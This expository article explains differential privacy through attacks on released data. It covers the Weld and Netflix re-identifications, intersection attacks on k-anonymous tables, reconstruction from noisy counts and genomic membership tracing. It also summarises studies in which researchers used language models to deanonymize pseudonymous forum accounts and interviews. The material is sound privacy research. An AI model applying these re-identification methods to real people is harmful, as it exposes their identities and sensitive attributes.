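# Linkage attacks and side information: the adversary that differential privacy assumes

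## Background: released data, side information and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on how an organisation turns personal data into something it publishes, such as a table of statistics or a trained machine-learning model. A computation that meets the condition produces any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not any one person's data is included. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard statement of the condition and is a revised version of the 2006 conference paper that introduced the idea. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since adopted differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

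The differential privacy guarantee is unusual because it holds even against an adversary who has unlimited computing power and may already know the data of everyone in the dataset but one. Few real attackers are nearly that strong. *Anonymization*, a review of the field by Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), reports a dispute between "formalists", who want privacy definitions that hold in any context, and "pragmatists", who think protection depends on who will see the data and under what rules. Much of the dispute is about whether it makes sense to plan for so strong an adversary.

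### What a hospital can publish

Suppose a hospital keeps a table of 1,000 patients, 130 of whom have diabetes. These are five of its rows.

| Name | Born | Sex | Postcode | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 May 1961 | F | 4051 | yes |
| Boris | 17 January 1984 | M | 4051 | no |
| Chen | 22 August 1990 | F | 4056 | no |
| Elsa | 30 June 1947 | F | 4053 | no |
| Farid | 9 November 1958 | M | 4053 | yes |

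The hospital could delete the names and publish the rest as record-level data, in which each row still corresponds to one patient. The remaining birth date, sex and postcode form a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes that can single a person out without naming them. As Gadotti and colleagues explain, a dataset with enough attributes makes most of its records unique. Anyone who knows Farid's birth date, sex and address can then carry out a linkage attack by finding the matching row and reading the last column. Side information is the knowledge the adversary brings to the attack, whether from a voter list or from living next door.

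The hospital could instead publish only counts, or train a model to predict diabetes from the other columns and publish the model. Neither contains a row for Farid, but Gadotti and colleagues class both as aggregate data and warn that aggregate data are not necessarily anonymous. A plain logistic regression, which fits one coefficient to each attribute, shows why. Fitting it makes the patients' predicted probabilities add up to the true number with diabetes, and if sex is one of the attributes, the same is true among women and among men separately. Someone who knows every patient's age, sex and postcode can therefore calculate these exact counts from the coefficients. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues make the general point that publishing the coefficients amounts to publishing sums over the secret column.

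### The adversary and four goals

An adversary is anyone who tries to learn about individuals from a release. Four things describe one: knowledge, access, computing power and goal.

The adversary's knowledge means side information. In attacks on records, this is usually information about the target. In attacks on aggregates, researchers often grant the adversary facts about other people too, sometimes including part of the original dataset. They also assume that the adversary knows how the hospital computed its figures. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), takes this assumption from cryptography, where a system is not considered secure if its security depends on keeping its workings secret.

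An adversary may have access to a single table fixed in advance, or to a query system that lets them choose each question after seeing the last answer. If the release is a model, the adversary may have its coefficients or see only its predictions. Their computing power may be limited to a laptop or, as in differential privacy, unlimited.

People use the terms for the adversary's goals loosely. Re-identification means attaching a name to a record that the hospital published without one. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from singling out, which means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. The paper's example is a Colombian woman over 60 who speaks fluent Mandarin. Attaching a name to that description requires outside information.

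Membership inference is deciding whether a given person's record was in the dataset. Membership alone can be sensitive, as when the dataset is the patient list of an abortion clinic, one of the cases in *Exposed!*, which calls the attack tracing. In attribute inference, the adversary knows some of a person's attributes and tries to learn another, for example using Farid's birth date and postcode to infer his diagnosis. Reconstruction is recovering whole or approximate records from statistics or from a model. *Exposed!* uses the term for getting a secret column right for nearly everyone, while Kulynych and colleagues use it for rebuilding one unknown record to within a chosen error.

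A success rate means little unless we know how well the adversary would have done without the release. At the hospital, 13% of patients have diabetes, so someone who knows that rate and always answers "no" is right 87% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues subtract this baseline from the success rate to get the attack's advantage. A study showing that diabetes is common among men in their sixties changes the odds that Farid has it, even if he never visited the hospital. Dwork, Smith and colleagues do not count inferences from such general facts about a population as attacks.

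### Two exact counts

An adversary can use a differencing attack to learn Farid's diagnosis even if the hospital refuses counting questions that cover fewer than 100 patients. The adversary first asks how many patients have diabetes and gets 130, then asks for the same count without men born on 9 November 1958 who live in postcode 4053 and gets 129. The hospital answers both questions because each covers at least 999 patients. Farid is the only patient left out of the second count, so the difference shows with certainty that he has diabetes.

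Disclosure can also be accidental. In an example from Nissim and colleagues, a professor writes in March that a university has 3,005 first-year students, 202 of them from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, another professor reports 201 such families among 3,004 students. A student who reads both articles and learns that their classmate John left in between can infer that his family earns over $350,000. Neither professor could have prevented this alone, since neither knew what the other would publish.

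### The definition

Both attacks work because the answers are exact. The remedy is to add random error, and the definition fixes how much is enough.

Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one person's data. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

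The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come only from the randomness inside M, so a computation without randomness fails the test unless it ignores the data altogether. The formula does not refer to how common diabetes is or to what anyone believes about Farid.

Epsilon limits how far the two output distributions may differ. When δ is zero, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that first used the name, gives the example of an insurer that consults the release before deciding on someone's application. The guarantee is relative, in that the person's presence in the data hardly changes their chance of getting cover compared with their absence. The insurer may still turn them down because of what the release shows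 about people in general.

Delta (δ) is the amount by which the outputs may exceed the limit, and it has to be very small. If the hospital published each patient's full row with probability δ and otherwise withheld it, the scheme would satisfy the formula with ε = 0. But with δ at one in a thousand, it would completely expose an average of one of the 1,000 patients per release. Dwork and colleagues reject such a "lottery" and want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

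There are two conventions for neighbouring datasets. A neighbour results from adding or removing a person under one, and from replacing one person's data under the other, which keeps the dataset the same size. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove convention becomes, at worst, 2ε under replacement.

The choice of privacy unit, or what counts as one person's data, is more consequential. The unit may be a record, a user, a household or a single event. If the hospital stores one row per visit and protects each row at ε = 1, a patient with twelve visits has a guarantee of only ε = 12, because the e^ε factors for the twelve rows multiply. In the draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if their units differ. NIST replaced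 the draft with a final version in March 2025. Organisations often advertise ε but state the unit only in the small print, so the unit is worth checking first.

### A count with noise

The standard way to meet the definition for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Adding or removing Farid changes the true count by at most one, so it shifts the density of the noisy count by at most one. At any given output, the original and shifted densities therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires with δ = 0.

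The average size of the error is 1/ε and its standard deviation is √2/ε. At ε = 1, the published count is off by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. At ε = 0.1, these figures are 10 and about 14. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so an average error of 10 is noticeable when the true answer is 130 but negligible in a national count of several million.

Now the adversary tries the differencing attack again. Suppose that side information about Farid's family and diet puts his chance of having diabetes at 50%. The two answers carry independent noise, and the adversary's best strategy is to guess "diabetes" whenever their difference exceeds one half. This guess is right about 62% of the time at ε = 1 and about 51% of the time at ε = 0.1. In the primer's noisy version of the university story, the two professors get counts of 204 and 199. One student's departure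 can't explain a difference of five, and a reader of both articles learns almost nothing about John.

Repeating the questions would undo this protection, because the noise averages out. An adversary who could ask both questions 10,000 times each at ε = 0.1, with fresh noise every time, would get Farid's diagnosis right more than 99% of the time. Under composition, the epsilons of successive releases about the same people add up, so those 20,000 answers have a total ε of 2,000, which gives no meaningful protection. Epsilons also add up across organisations. If two hospitals share patients and each publishes at ε, the guarantee for those patients is 2ε.

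Post-processing costs nothing. Whatever anyone later does with a release, without going back to the original data, leaves its epsilon and delta unchanged.

### The informed adversary

In the differencing attack, the second count only told the adversary how many patients other than Farid have diabetes. An adversary who already knows whether each of those patients has diabetes needs only one noisy count. The adversary subtracts the 129 other patients with diabetes and guesses that Farid has it too if more than one half remains. Starting from the same even odds as before, this guess is right about 70% of the time at ε = 1 and about 52% at ε = 0.1, which is more often than with two noisy counts.

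The informed adversary knows every record in the dataset except the target's. In the 2006 version of their paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues took the term from earlier work and also allowed for an adversary who lacks several records. The formula for differential privacy has no term for the adversary's knowledge, but its neighbouring datasets match the possibilities an informed adversary is left with. Suppose the adversary knows 999 records and wonders only whether Farid's is there as well. Only two datasets are possible, one with Farid's record and one without, and these are neighbours. The formula limits how well anyone can tell them apart from any output, and because it must hold for every neighbouring pair, the limit applies whatever the other 999 records contain. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues conclude in the 2006 version that the protection extends to an adversary with any amount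 of prior knowledge.

Researchers use two slightly different versions of this adversary. In the membership version, the adversary knows even Farid's record, including his diagnosis, and is unsure only whether the hospital used it. For attribute inference and reconstruction, Kulynych and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know the target's record but has a probability distribution over what it might be. The baseline comes from this distribution. They concede that the model might seem overly strong but defend it as a worst case. Any limit on this adversary's success also applies to attackers who know less, and to an attacker who knows the other records because they planted them.

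## Linkage attacks carried out on released records

The researchers who have attacked real releases knew far less than the informed adversary does. Some identified many of their targets using little more than a voter list or a handful of film ratings.

### The governor and the film fans

Latanya Sweeney carried out the best-known attack in the 1990s, when she was a graduate student at MIT. The Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees, had given researchers a file of hospital visits that omitted names but included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three attributes with names and addresses, and used it to look for the state's governor, William Weld. She reported in *k-anonymity* (2002) that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only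 Weld among those three lived in his ZIP code. She also estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle later put the figure at about 63%.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. The records held only ratings and dates, which made them harder to link to people than records with birth dates or postcodes. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that ratings and dates could still identify subscribers, because hardly any two people rate the same films in the same way at the same time.

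Their algorithm scores every record by how well it fits what the adversary knows. It weights each film by one divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a match on a film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as a match on one with 100,000. The algorithm accepts the top record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise reports no match.

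Most of the results come from simulations in which Narayanan and Shmatikov took the adversary's side information from the target's own Netflix record and introduced errors into some of it. Eight ratings with dates uniquely identified 99% of records, even when two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days uniquely identified 68%. Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so a convincing match might still have been the wrong person. To test for this, they deleted the target's record and ran the attack again. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reported that the target was missing.

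"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) as side information about people in the Netflix data. It covered only about 50 reviewers because the site's terms restricted automated collection. Two of them matched a Netflix record, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second-best candidate's. Nobody confirmed the matches with the two people, but chance is an unlikely explanation for margins that wide. The evidence that a few ratings can single out a record is very strong, but the evidence from real side information is limited to these two matches.

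### Hiding in a group

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity to counter linkage attacks. It requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release to occur in at least k rows. A hospital can meet this requirement by making the values coarser. It might replace Farid's birth date with "1950s" and his postcode with 405*, and continue until at least k − 1 other patients share his values. A neighbour who knows Farid's age and address then finds at least k matching rows.

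An attacker may be able to learn a person's diagnosis without knowing which row is theirs. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an invented 4-anonymous hospital table in which all four patients in their thirties have cancer. Anyone who knows that a 35-year-old is in the table can infer that this person has cancer.

Two later definitions are meant to fix this. Under l-diversity, each group must contain a mix of sensitive values. In the version that Ganta and colleagues use, the entropy of those values must be at least log l, the entropy of l equally common values. Under t-closeness, the distribution of sensitive values in each group must be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. An adversary who finds someone's group then learns little beyond what the whole table shows.

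All three definitions leave the publisher to decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. That is reasonable for a hospital table with a birth date and a postcode. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that it is unworkable for the Netflix data, because a colleague might have heard the target talk about any film. Any column could be side information about one subscriber and a secret about another.

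### Two hospitals and one patient

Even with the right columns, a second release can undo the protection. In the main example from Ganta and colleagues, two hospitals in the same city each publish a k-anonymous table, the first with k = 4 and the second with k = 6. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has recently been to both hospitals. These are the rows that could be hers:

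| Release | Group that fits Alice | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | ZIP 130**, under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| Second hospital | ZIP 130**, under 35 | AIDS, tuberculosis, tuberculosis, flu, cancer, cancer |

The employer can't determine Alice's condition from either table alone. Her two groups also have modest l-diversity, with l = 2.8 in the first table and l = 3.7 in the second. But AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so if Alice went to both hospitals about the same illness, the employer now knows she has AIDS.

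Ganta and colleagues then tried this intersection attack on two standard research extracts of census data, the Adult dataset with 30,162 people and an IPUMS dataset with 70,187. From each, they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people and anonymised the samples independently. They used occupation in place of the diagnosis. For each shared person, they looked up the person's group in both releases and kept only the occupations that appeared in both groups.

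At k = 5, this left exactly one occupation for about 12% of the shared people in the Adult data and about 60% in the IPUMS data, or roughly 600 and 3,000 people. The remaining occupation had to be correct, since each person had the same one in both samples. Four or fewer occupations remained for more than 60% of the shared people in Adult and around 95% in IPUMS. Part of the difference arises because Adult has only 14 occupation codes, while IPUMS has 247. A large group may contain nearly all 14, so comparing two such groups rules out very little.

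The set-up favours the adversary in two ways. Ganta and colleagues assume that the adversary can always find the target's group, but for one anonymisation method a simple rule found it for only about 70% of people. People's occupations also stayed the same in both samples, whereas real patients often go to different hospitals for different complaints. The share of exposed people fell as k, the minimum group size, rose.

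Switching to l-diversity or t-closeness reduced the damage but did not stop it, because two varied lists can still have only one entry in common. Both methods also made the groups much larger, which blurs the detail researchers want from record-level data. In the IPUMS data at k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 with l = 5, and to nearly 1,300 with t = 0.4.

Other researchers had already tried to account for side information that a publisher can't foresee. Ganta and colleagues discuss schemes by Martin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which measure the adversary's knowledge by the size of the smallest logical formula that can express it. For example, "Alice does not have flu" is a small formula. The publisher picks a maximum size, and the scheme guarantees protection against any adversary who knows less than that.

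A second hospital's table exceeds any such limit, because it contains something about every patient in it, so the formula needed to express it grows with the number of patients. By this measure Alice's employer is an extremely well-informed adversary, even though the employer only downloaded a second file. Schemes that take account of other releases don't help either, because they assume that the publisher knows about those releases, and neither hospital knew what the other would publish.

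Ganta and colleagues stress that nobody designed the earlier schemes for independent releases, and they don't present the attack as a flaw in those schemes. But hospitals do publish independently, and a second public table could give an attacker more side information than almost any realistic limit would allow. This is a good reason for a definition that sets no limit. Differential privacy sets none, and Ganta and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect.

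### From columns to free text

Sweeney's attack and the Netflix attack both needed data organized in columns. Most of what people write online is free text, which for years protected pseudonymous accounts because a skilled investigator needed hours to link one to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used large language models to do the investigator's work.

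Their attack has four stages. A model first summarizes each account's posts as a profile of facts and habits, such as job, city and interests. Software then turns the profiles into numerical vectors and retrieves the candidates closest to the target. Next, a model reads the shortlist and picks one candidate or none. The last stage gives each pick a confidence score, so the adversary can discard the doubtful ones. They report recall, the share of findable targets that the attack matches correctly, and precision, the share of its matches that are correct.

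Lermen and colleagues collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, so the correct matches were known. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the attack had to find each person's account among about 89,000. At 90% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix attack to jobs, schools and cities had a recall of 0.1%. Vector search alone raised this to 26%, and having the model also read the shortlist raised it to about 55%. The paper's headline figure is up to 68% recall at 90% precision, which the attack reached on the LinkedIn task with only 1,000 candidates.

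Lermen and colleagues ran two further tests on Reddit, in which they split each user's history in two and had the attack match the halves. In the first, the halves came from before and after a one-year gap. The attack matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision, with 10,000 candidates to choose from. In the second, the halves came from different film forums and the attack relied on film reviews. Recall at 90% precision was only 8.5%, ranging from 3% for users who had mentioned a single film in both halves to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. As with Netflix, success depends heavily on how much the release and the side information overlap.

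Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests probably overstate recall. People who link their forum account to their real name may not be trying hard to hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. The researchers argue that the rate of false matches should still carry over to real targets.

The results are harder to accept for targets who have no counterpart to find, because every target in the main tests had one. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a counterpart, a version of the attack would still find about 9% of the targets who did, at 90% precision. This would require the attack to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people without a counterpart, but the test included only 5,000 such people. Even with no false matches among those 5,000, the true false-match rate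 could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the matches would be correct.

### Interviews with the names taken out

Attacks on real pseudonymous text are hard to check. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search the interviews of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but they couldn't be certain. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They had no list of the participants, so they could not tell how many identifications they had missed.

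Wen and Li, of Northeastern University, built a test with known answers. They had a language model write an interview for each of 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, based on that person's public details. Reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

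The five best of fifteen model configurations identified the right person in 47–48% of the interviews without using search results from the source forum. Three models with openly available weights identified 15–28% of the people without any web search, using only what they had retained from training. Such a model therefore gives an adversary side information about many people. For six configurations, keeping only the answers that the model itself rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

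Masking names did little to prevent these attacks. Wen and Li took 143 of the interviews that at least one attacker could already identify and ran a standard program to mask names, places and similar items in them. At least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the masked interviews. Because the sample included only vulnerable interviews, this figure doesn't show how common such interviews are. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time.

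Better rewriting protects speakers much more. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested a rewriting method on 53 real Anthropic interviews that an agent had traced to a person or a small group. The method uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify each speaker, then rewrites only those passages. They measured the usefulness of the rewritten interviews by how many combinations of a fact about the speaker and a fact about the speaker's views a reader could still recover.

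| Treatment | Re-identified out of 53, range over three attackers | Combinations still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking of names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Adaptive rewriting | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per token | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The differentially private method performs poorly here, but its privacy unit is a token, a word or part of a word. By composition, an interview of 1,000 tokens at ε = 10 each has a total ε of 10,000, so even the version that destroyed the text offers the speaker no meaningful formal guarantee. Adaptive rewriting held up well against three particular attackers, but it has no formal guarantee either, as Li and colleagues say.

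*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports a more optimistic result for medical text. The researchers combined thirteen programs for detecting identifiers and replaced everything that any of them flagged with a realistic substitute. They tested this method on 400 German hospital discharge letters and 58,636 e-mails from the energy company Enron, among other texts. The linkage attack, described in the preprint of the same name, compares the words that surround mentions of a person in different documents. It ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original e-mails and 0.9% of the time after replacement, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. On the discharge letters, even the trained attacker did no better than guessing.

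Most of what leaked was text the programs had missed. When the researchers required two programs to agree before replacing anything, the number of names left in the e-mails rose from 152 to 1,816 and linkage rose to 5.1%. Maier concludes that pseudonymised clinical text has become very safe, given enough detectors. That conclusion holds for an adversary who compares documents within a collection. Wen and Li's attackers instead searched the web for the person behind an unusual career, and replacing names does not address that attack.

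### The dispute over how often it works

Sceptics accept that these attacks happened but doubt that they reveal much about the risk to carefully de-identified data. Daniel Barth-Jones re-examined Sweeney's case in *The "Re-Identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents but only about 54,000 names on its voter list. An unregistered man there could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, so the list alone could not prove the match. Barth-Jones argues that the identification could be confirmed only because Weld was a public figure whose hospital stay had been in the news. US health privacy rules have also changed since, and under their standard checklist hospitals must remove full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

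The review most cited in defense of de-identification is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011). They found fourteen attacks, which re-identified 26% of records on average. Only two of the fourteen targeted data that met existing de-identification standards, and the one on health data re-identified about 0.013% of records. El Emam and colleagues considered the evidence too thin to decide whether de-identification works.

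Some specialists still judge the risk to be low for particular kinds of data. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Jwa, 2026), a panel rated 34 types of brain-imaging data, from curated research data to summary tables. The ratings suggest that between 38% and 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions, subject to safeguards that depend on the context. These ratings are expert opinion, not the results of a test against attackers.

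Linkage attacks can also work on people who are not famous. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), Sweeney took 81 local news stories about people who had gone to hospital in Washington State, most of them not famous, and matched 35 of the stories to a single record each in the state's hospital data. That dataset did not meet the federal standard, however, so the result does not refute the sceptics' main claim.

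Aloni Cohen's *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) comes closer to refuting it. The online course provider edX had released student records that satisfied k-anonymity and, according to edX, complied with US law on student privacy. Cohen used LinkedIn to re-identify three students and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. In *No Silver Bullet* (2014), Narayanan and Edward Felten had already objected that low estimates of risk generally depend on unrealistically narrow assumptions about what an adversary knows, which leave out adversaries such as Alice's employer.

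The two sides are partly answering different questions. Three confirmed students disprove a claim that nobody in a release can be re-identified, but they are almost no evidence of how many people an ordinary adversary would find. Wen and Li's own figures differ widely, from about 48% for interviews built around people with a public profile to 3.4% verified in the real collection. They warn against reading either figure as a rate for the population at large, which neither is.

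A failed attack doesn't prove that a release is safe either, because the publisher can't take the release back when attackers improve. On the 143 interviews before any masking, a model from April 2025 with web search identified 42% of the people, and a model from July 2026 identified 95%.

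## Proofs that accurate statistics allow reconstruction

If a publisher releases only totals, a linkage attack has no rows to match, but an attacker can still work out individual values from totals for overlapping groups. Since 2003, researchers have proved theorems about how much error a publisher must add to prevent this.

### Four businesses and five totals

*An American privacy emergency* (2026), a blog post by Cynthia Dwork and six other researchers, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. They wrote it to oppose a US Commerce Department order that limits statistical agencies to coarser categories, rounding and withheld figures. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids publishing the headcount of a single business, so every published total covers two. With invented headcounts, the totals might look like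 this:

| Published total | Businesses it covers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-related, North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 19 |
| Beer-related, South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 31 |
| Brewing, whole county | Both breweries | 23 |
| Bottling, whole county | Both bottlers | 27 |
| Publicly owned, whole county | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 36 |

If every business has at least one employee, the first four totals are consistent with the North Bend brewery having any number of employees from 1 to 18.

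The fifth total lets the adversary work out each business's employee count. Adding the brewing total to the publicly owned total gives 59, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 31 employees leaves 28, so the North Bend brewery has 14. The North Bend bottler therefore has 5 employees, the South Bend brewery 9 and the South Bend bottler 22. The only side information the adversary needs is which businesses each total covers.

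Rounding helps only partly. If the agency rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, the adversary could still work out that the North Bend brewery has between 8 and 21 employees.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics guards against this kind of algebra by withholding some figures from its main employment dataset, so that nobody can derive the sensitive ones from the rest. But its method assumes an adversary with no outside data, and a business owner knows their own headcount. The blog post builds on a simpler case from Nathan Goldschlag's *A new threat to economic data*, published by the think tank EIG. If a county has two breweries and publishes their exact total employment, either owner can subtract their own staff and learn the competitor's headcount.

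### Every subset and unlimited time

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error is enough to prevent reconstruction of a secret column of n yes-or-no values. In the hospital's diabetes column, n is 1,000 and each value is recorded as a one or a zero. The adversary can tell the patients apart by their other attributes but doesn't know any of their diagnoses. The adversary can ask about any subset of patients, and the hospital replies with the number in that subset who have diabetes, with an error of at most E. The hospital can introduce the error by any method, such as random noise or rounding.

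Suppose the hospital answers this question for every possible subset, and the adversary has unlimited computing power. The adversary tries every possible column of 1,000 ones and zeros. They compare each candidate's count in each subset with the hospital's answer and discard the candidate if the two ever differ by more than E. The true column always passes this test. Other columns may pass too, and the adversary picks any one of the columns that pass.

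The proof that this column must be nearly right, as *Exposed!* presents it, uses only two of the subsets:

- **The 870 patients without diabetes.** Their true count is zero, so the hospital's answer is at most E. The candidate's count is within E of that answer, so it is at most 2E. The candidate therefore gives diabetes to at most 2E healthy patients.
- **The 130 patients with diabetes.** The hospital's answer is at least 130 − E, so the candidate's count is at least 130 − 2E. The candidate therefore misses at most 2E of them.

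In total, the candidate is wrong about at most 4E patients. The adversary doesn't need to know which two subsets these are, because the candidate passed the test on every subset.

If every answer is within 10 of the truth, the adversary gets at most 40 of the 1,000 diagnoses wrong, compared with 130 for someone who always answers "no". *Exposed!* calls a method of release blatantly nonprivate if some attack recovers at least nine tenths of the secret column, whatever the column contains. By this standard, the hospital's method is blatantly nonprivate if its errors are always below 25, or one fortieth of n. Because the attack works on every possible column, it can't depend on a general pattern such as a link between age and diabetes.

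Nobody could carry out this attack on 1,000 patients, since the number of subsets has 302 digits. But as Dwork and colleagues point out, the theorem still means that the hospital can't publish a single noisy table that would accurately answer any counting question researchers later think of. Even if they asked only a few questions, the table would have to contain accurate answers to every possible one, which would reveal the column. The hospital therefore has to choose which questions to answer accurately.

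### Fewer questions, smaller errors

Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that runs on an ordinary computer. As De's *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) restates it, the adversary asks on the order of n log² n questions, each about a random subset, and succeeds if the errors are well below the square root of n. For 1,000 patients, that is about 100,000 questions, ignoring constant factors.

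The adversary now uses a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, instead of trying every column. Each patient's value may be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem quick to solve. The adversary finds values that bring every count within E of the hospital's answer, then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a candidate column is wrong about 100 patients, half of them in each direction. In a random subset, the mistakes mostly offset each other, so the candidate's count typically differs from the true count by about 5, which is half the square root of 100. More generally, a column that is wrong about a fixed share of the patients typically gives counts that are off by an amount proportional to √n. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than this, someone who asks enough questions can rule out the bad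 candidate. Dinur and Nissim also described methods that protect privacy with errors only slightly larger than √n, which shows that the threshold is about right.

The faster attack requires more accurate answers. *Exposed!* gives exact figures for a later attack by Dwork and Sergey Yekhanin, which uses only 2n questions. The questions follow a fixed pattern, so adding some answers and subtracting others isolates each patient's value. The hospital's errors carry over into these values, but the sum of their squares is limited, and an error must reach one half to change a rounded value. This attack gets at most 16E² patients wrong, whereas trying every column gets at most 4E wrong.

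| People in the data | Largest error at which trying every column recovers 90% | Largest error at which the 2n-question attack is sure to recover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 77 |

A publisher with a million records could therefore add errors of a few hundred, which most users of the statistics would never notice, and the fast attack would no longer be guaranteed to work. The slow attack would still work in principle, but it requires the publisher to answer an impossible number of questions.

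Occasional large errors don't provide much protection. In 2007 Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proposed a linear program that minimises the total mismatch with the answers, without requiring each answer to be close. It works even if a small fixed share of the answers are completely wrong. Cohen and Nissim used this program against Diffix, a commercial query system, in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018). They also simulated it with normally distributed noise, with standard deviations from 1 to 20 and between 50 and 2,950 questions. The simulations were a useful check because the 2007 proof does not strictly cover the subset counts they used. Against Diffix, they used many more questions than the level of noise seemed to require.

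### Finding one person in many averages

Preventing reconstruction is a weak requirement, since a publisher could meet it and still release the full records of 50 randomly chosen patients. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that publishers should also prevent membership inference, or tracing, which works on much simpler statistics.

The best-known case comes from genetics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a method for detecting a person's DNA in forensic samples that contain DNA from many people. The method compares the person's DNA with the mixture at many positions where human DNA commonly varies. In laboratory experiments, it detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

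The same method works on a table of averages, which is also a kind of mixture. Researchers looking for the genetic causes of a disease often published, for each position, how common each variant was among their patients. Someone with a target's DNA could use such a table to find out whether the target was one of the patients and therefore had the disease.

With 1,000 patients, each person moves each average by about a tenth of a percentage point towards their own variant. The adversary compares the published averages with those of a reference group of similar ancestry, measures how far each difference goes in the direction of the target's variant, and adds up the results. A single position is useless because chance differences between the groups are around 3 percentage points, about 30 times the target's contribution. But across d positions and n patients, the target's contributions add up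 to roughly d/n, while the chance differences partly cancel and their sum grows only like √(d/n). The adversary can therefore detect the target once d is a few times larger than n, and a genotyping chip can measure hundreds of thousands of positions.

Geneticists had not expected this. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, reports that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, responded by severely restricting access to these averages in the studies they fund. Dinur and Nissim's theorem would not have led geneticists to expect the attack, because reconstruction generally requires more accurate answers, more complicated statistics or more knowledge about the other participants.

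Homer's attack assumes exact averages, but *Robust Traceability* shows that adding moderate noise may not prevent this kind of attack. Its adversary has the target's record, the distorted averages and the record of just one other person from the same population. The adversary measures how closely each record correlates with the averages, and concludes that the target is in the data if the target's correlation exceeds the other person's by a set margin.

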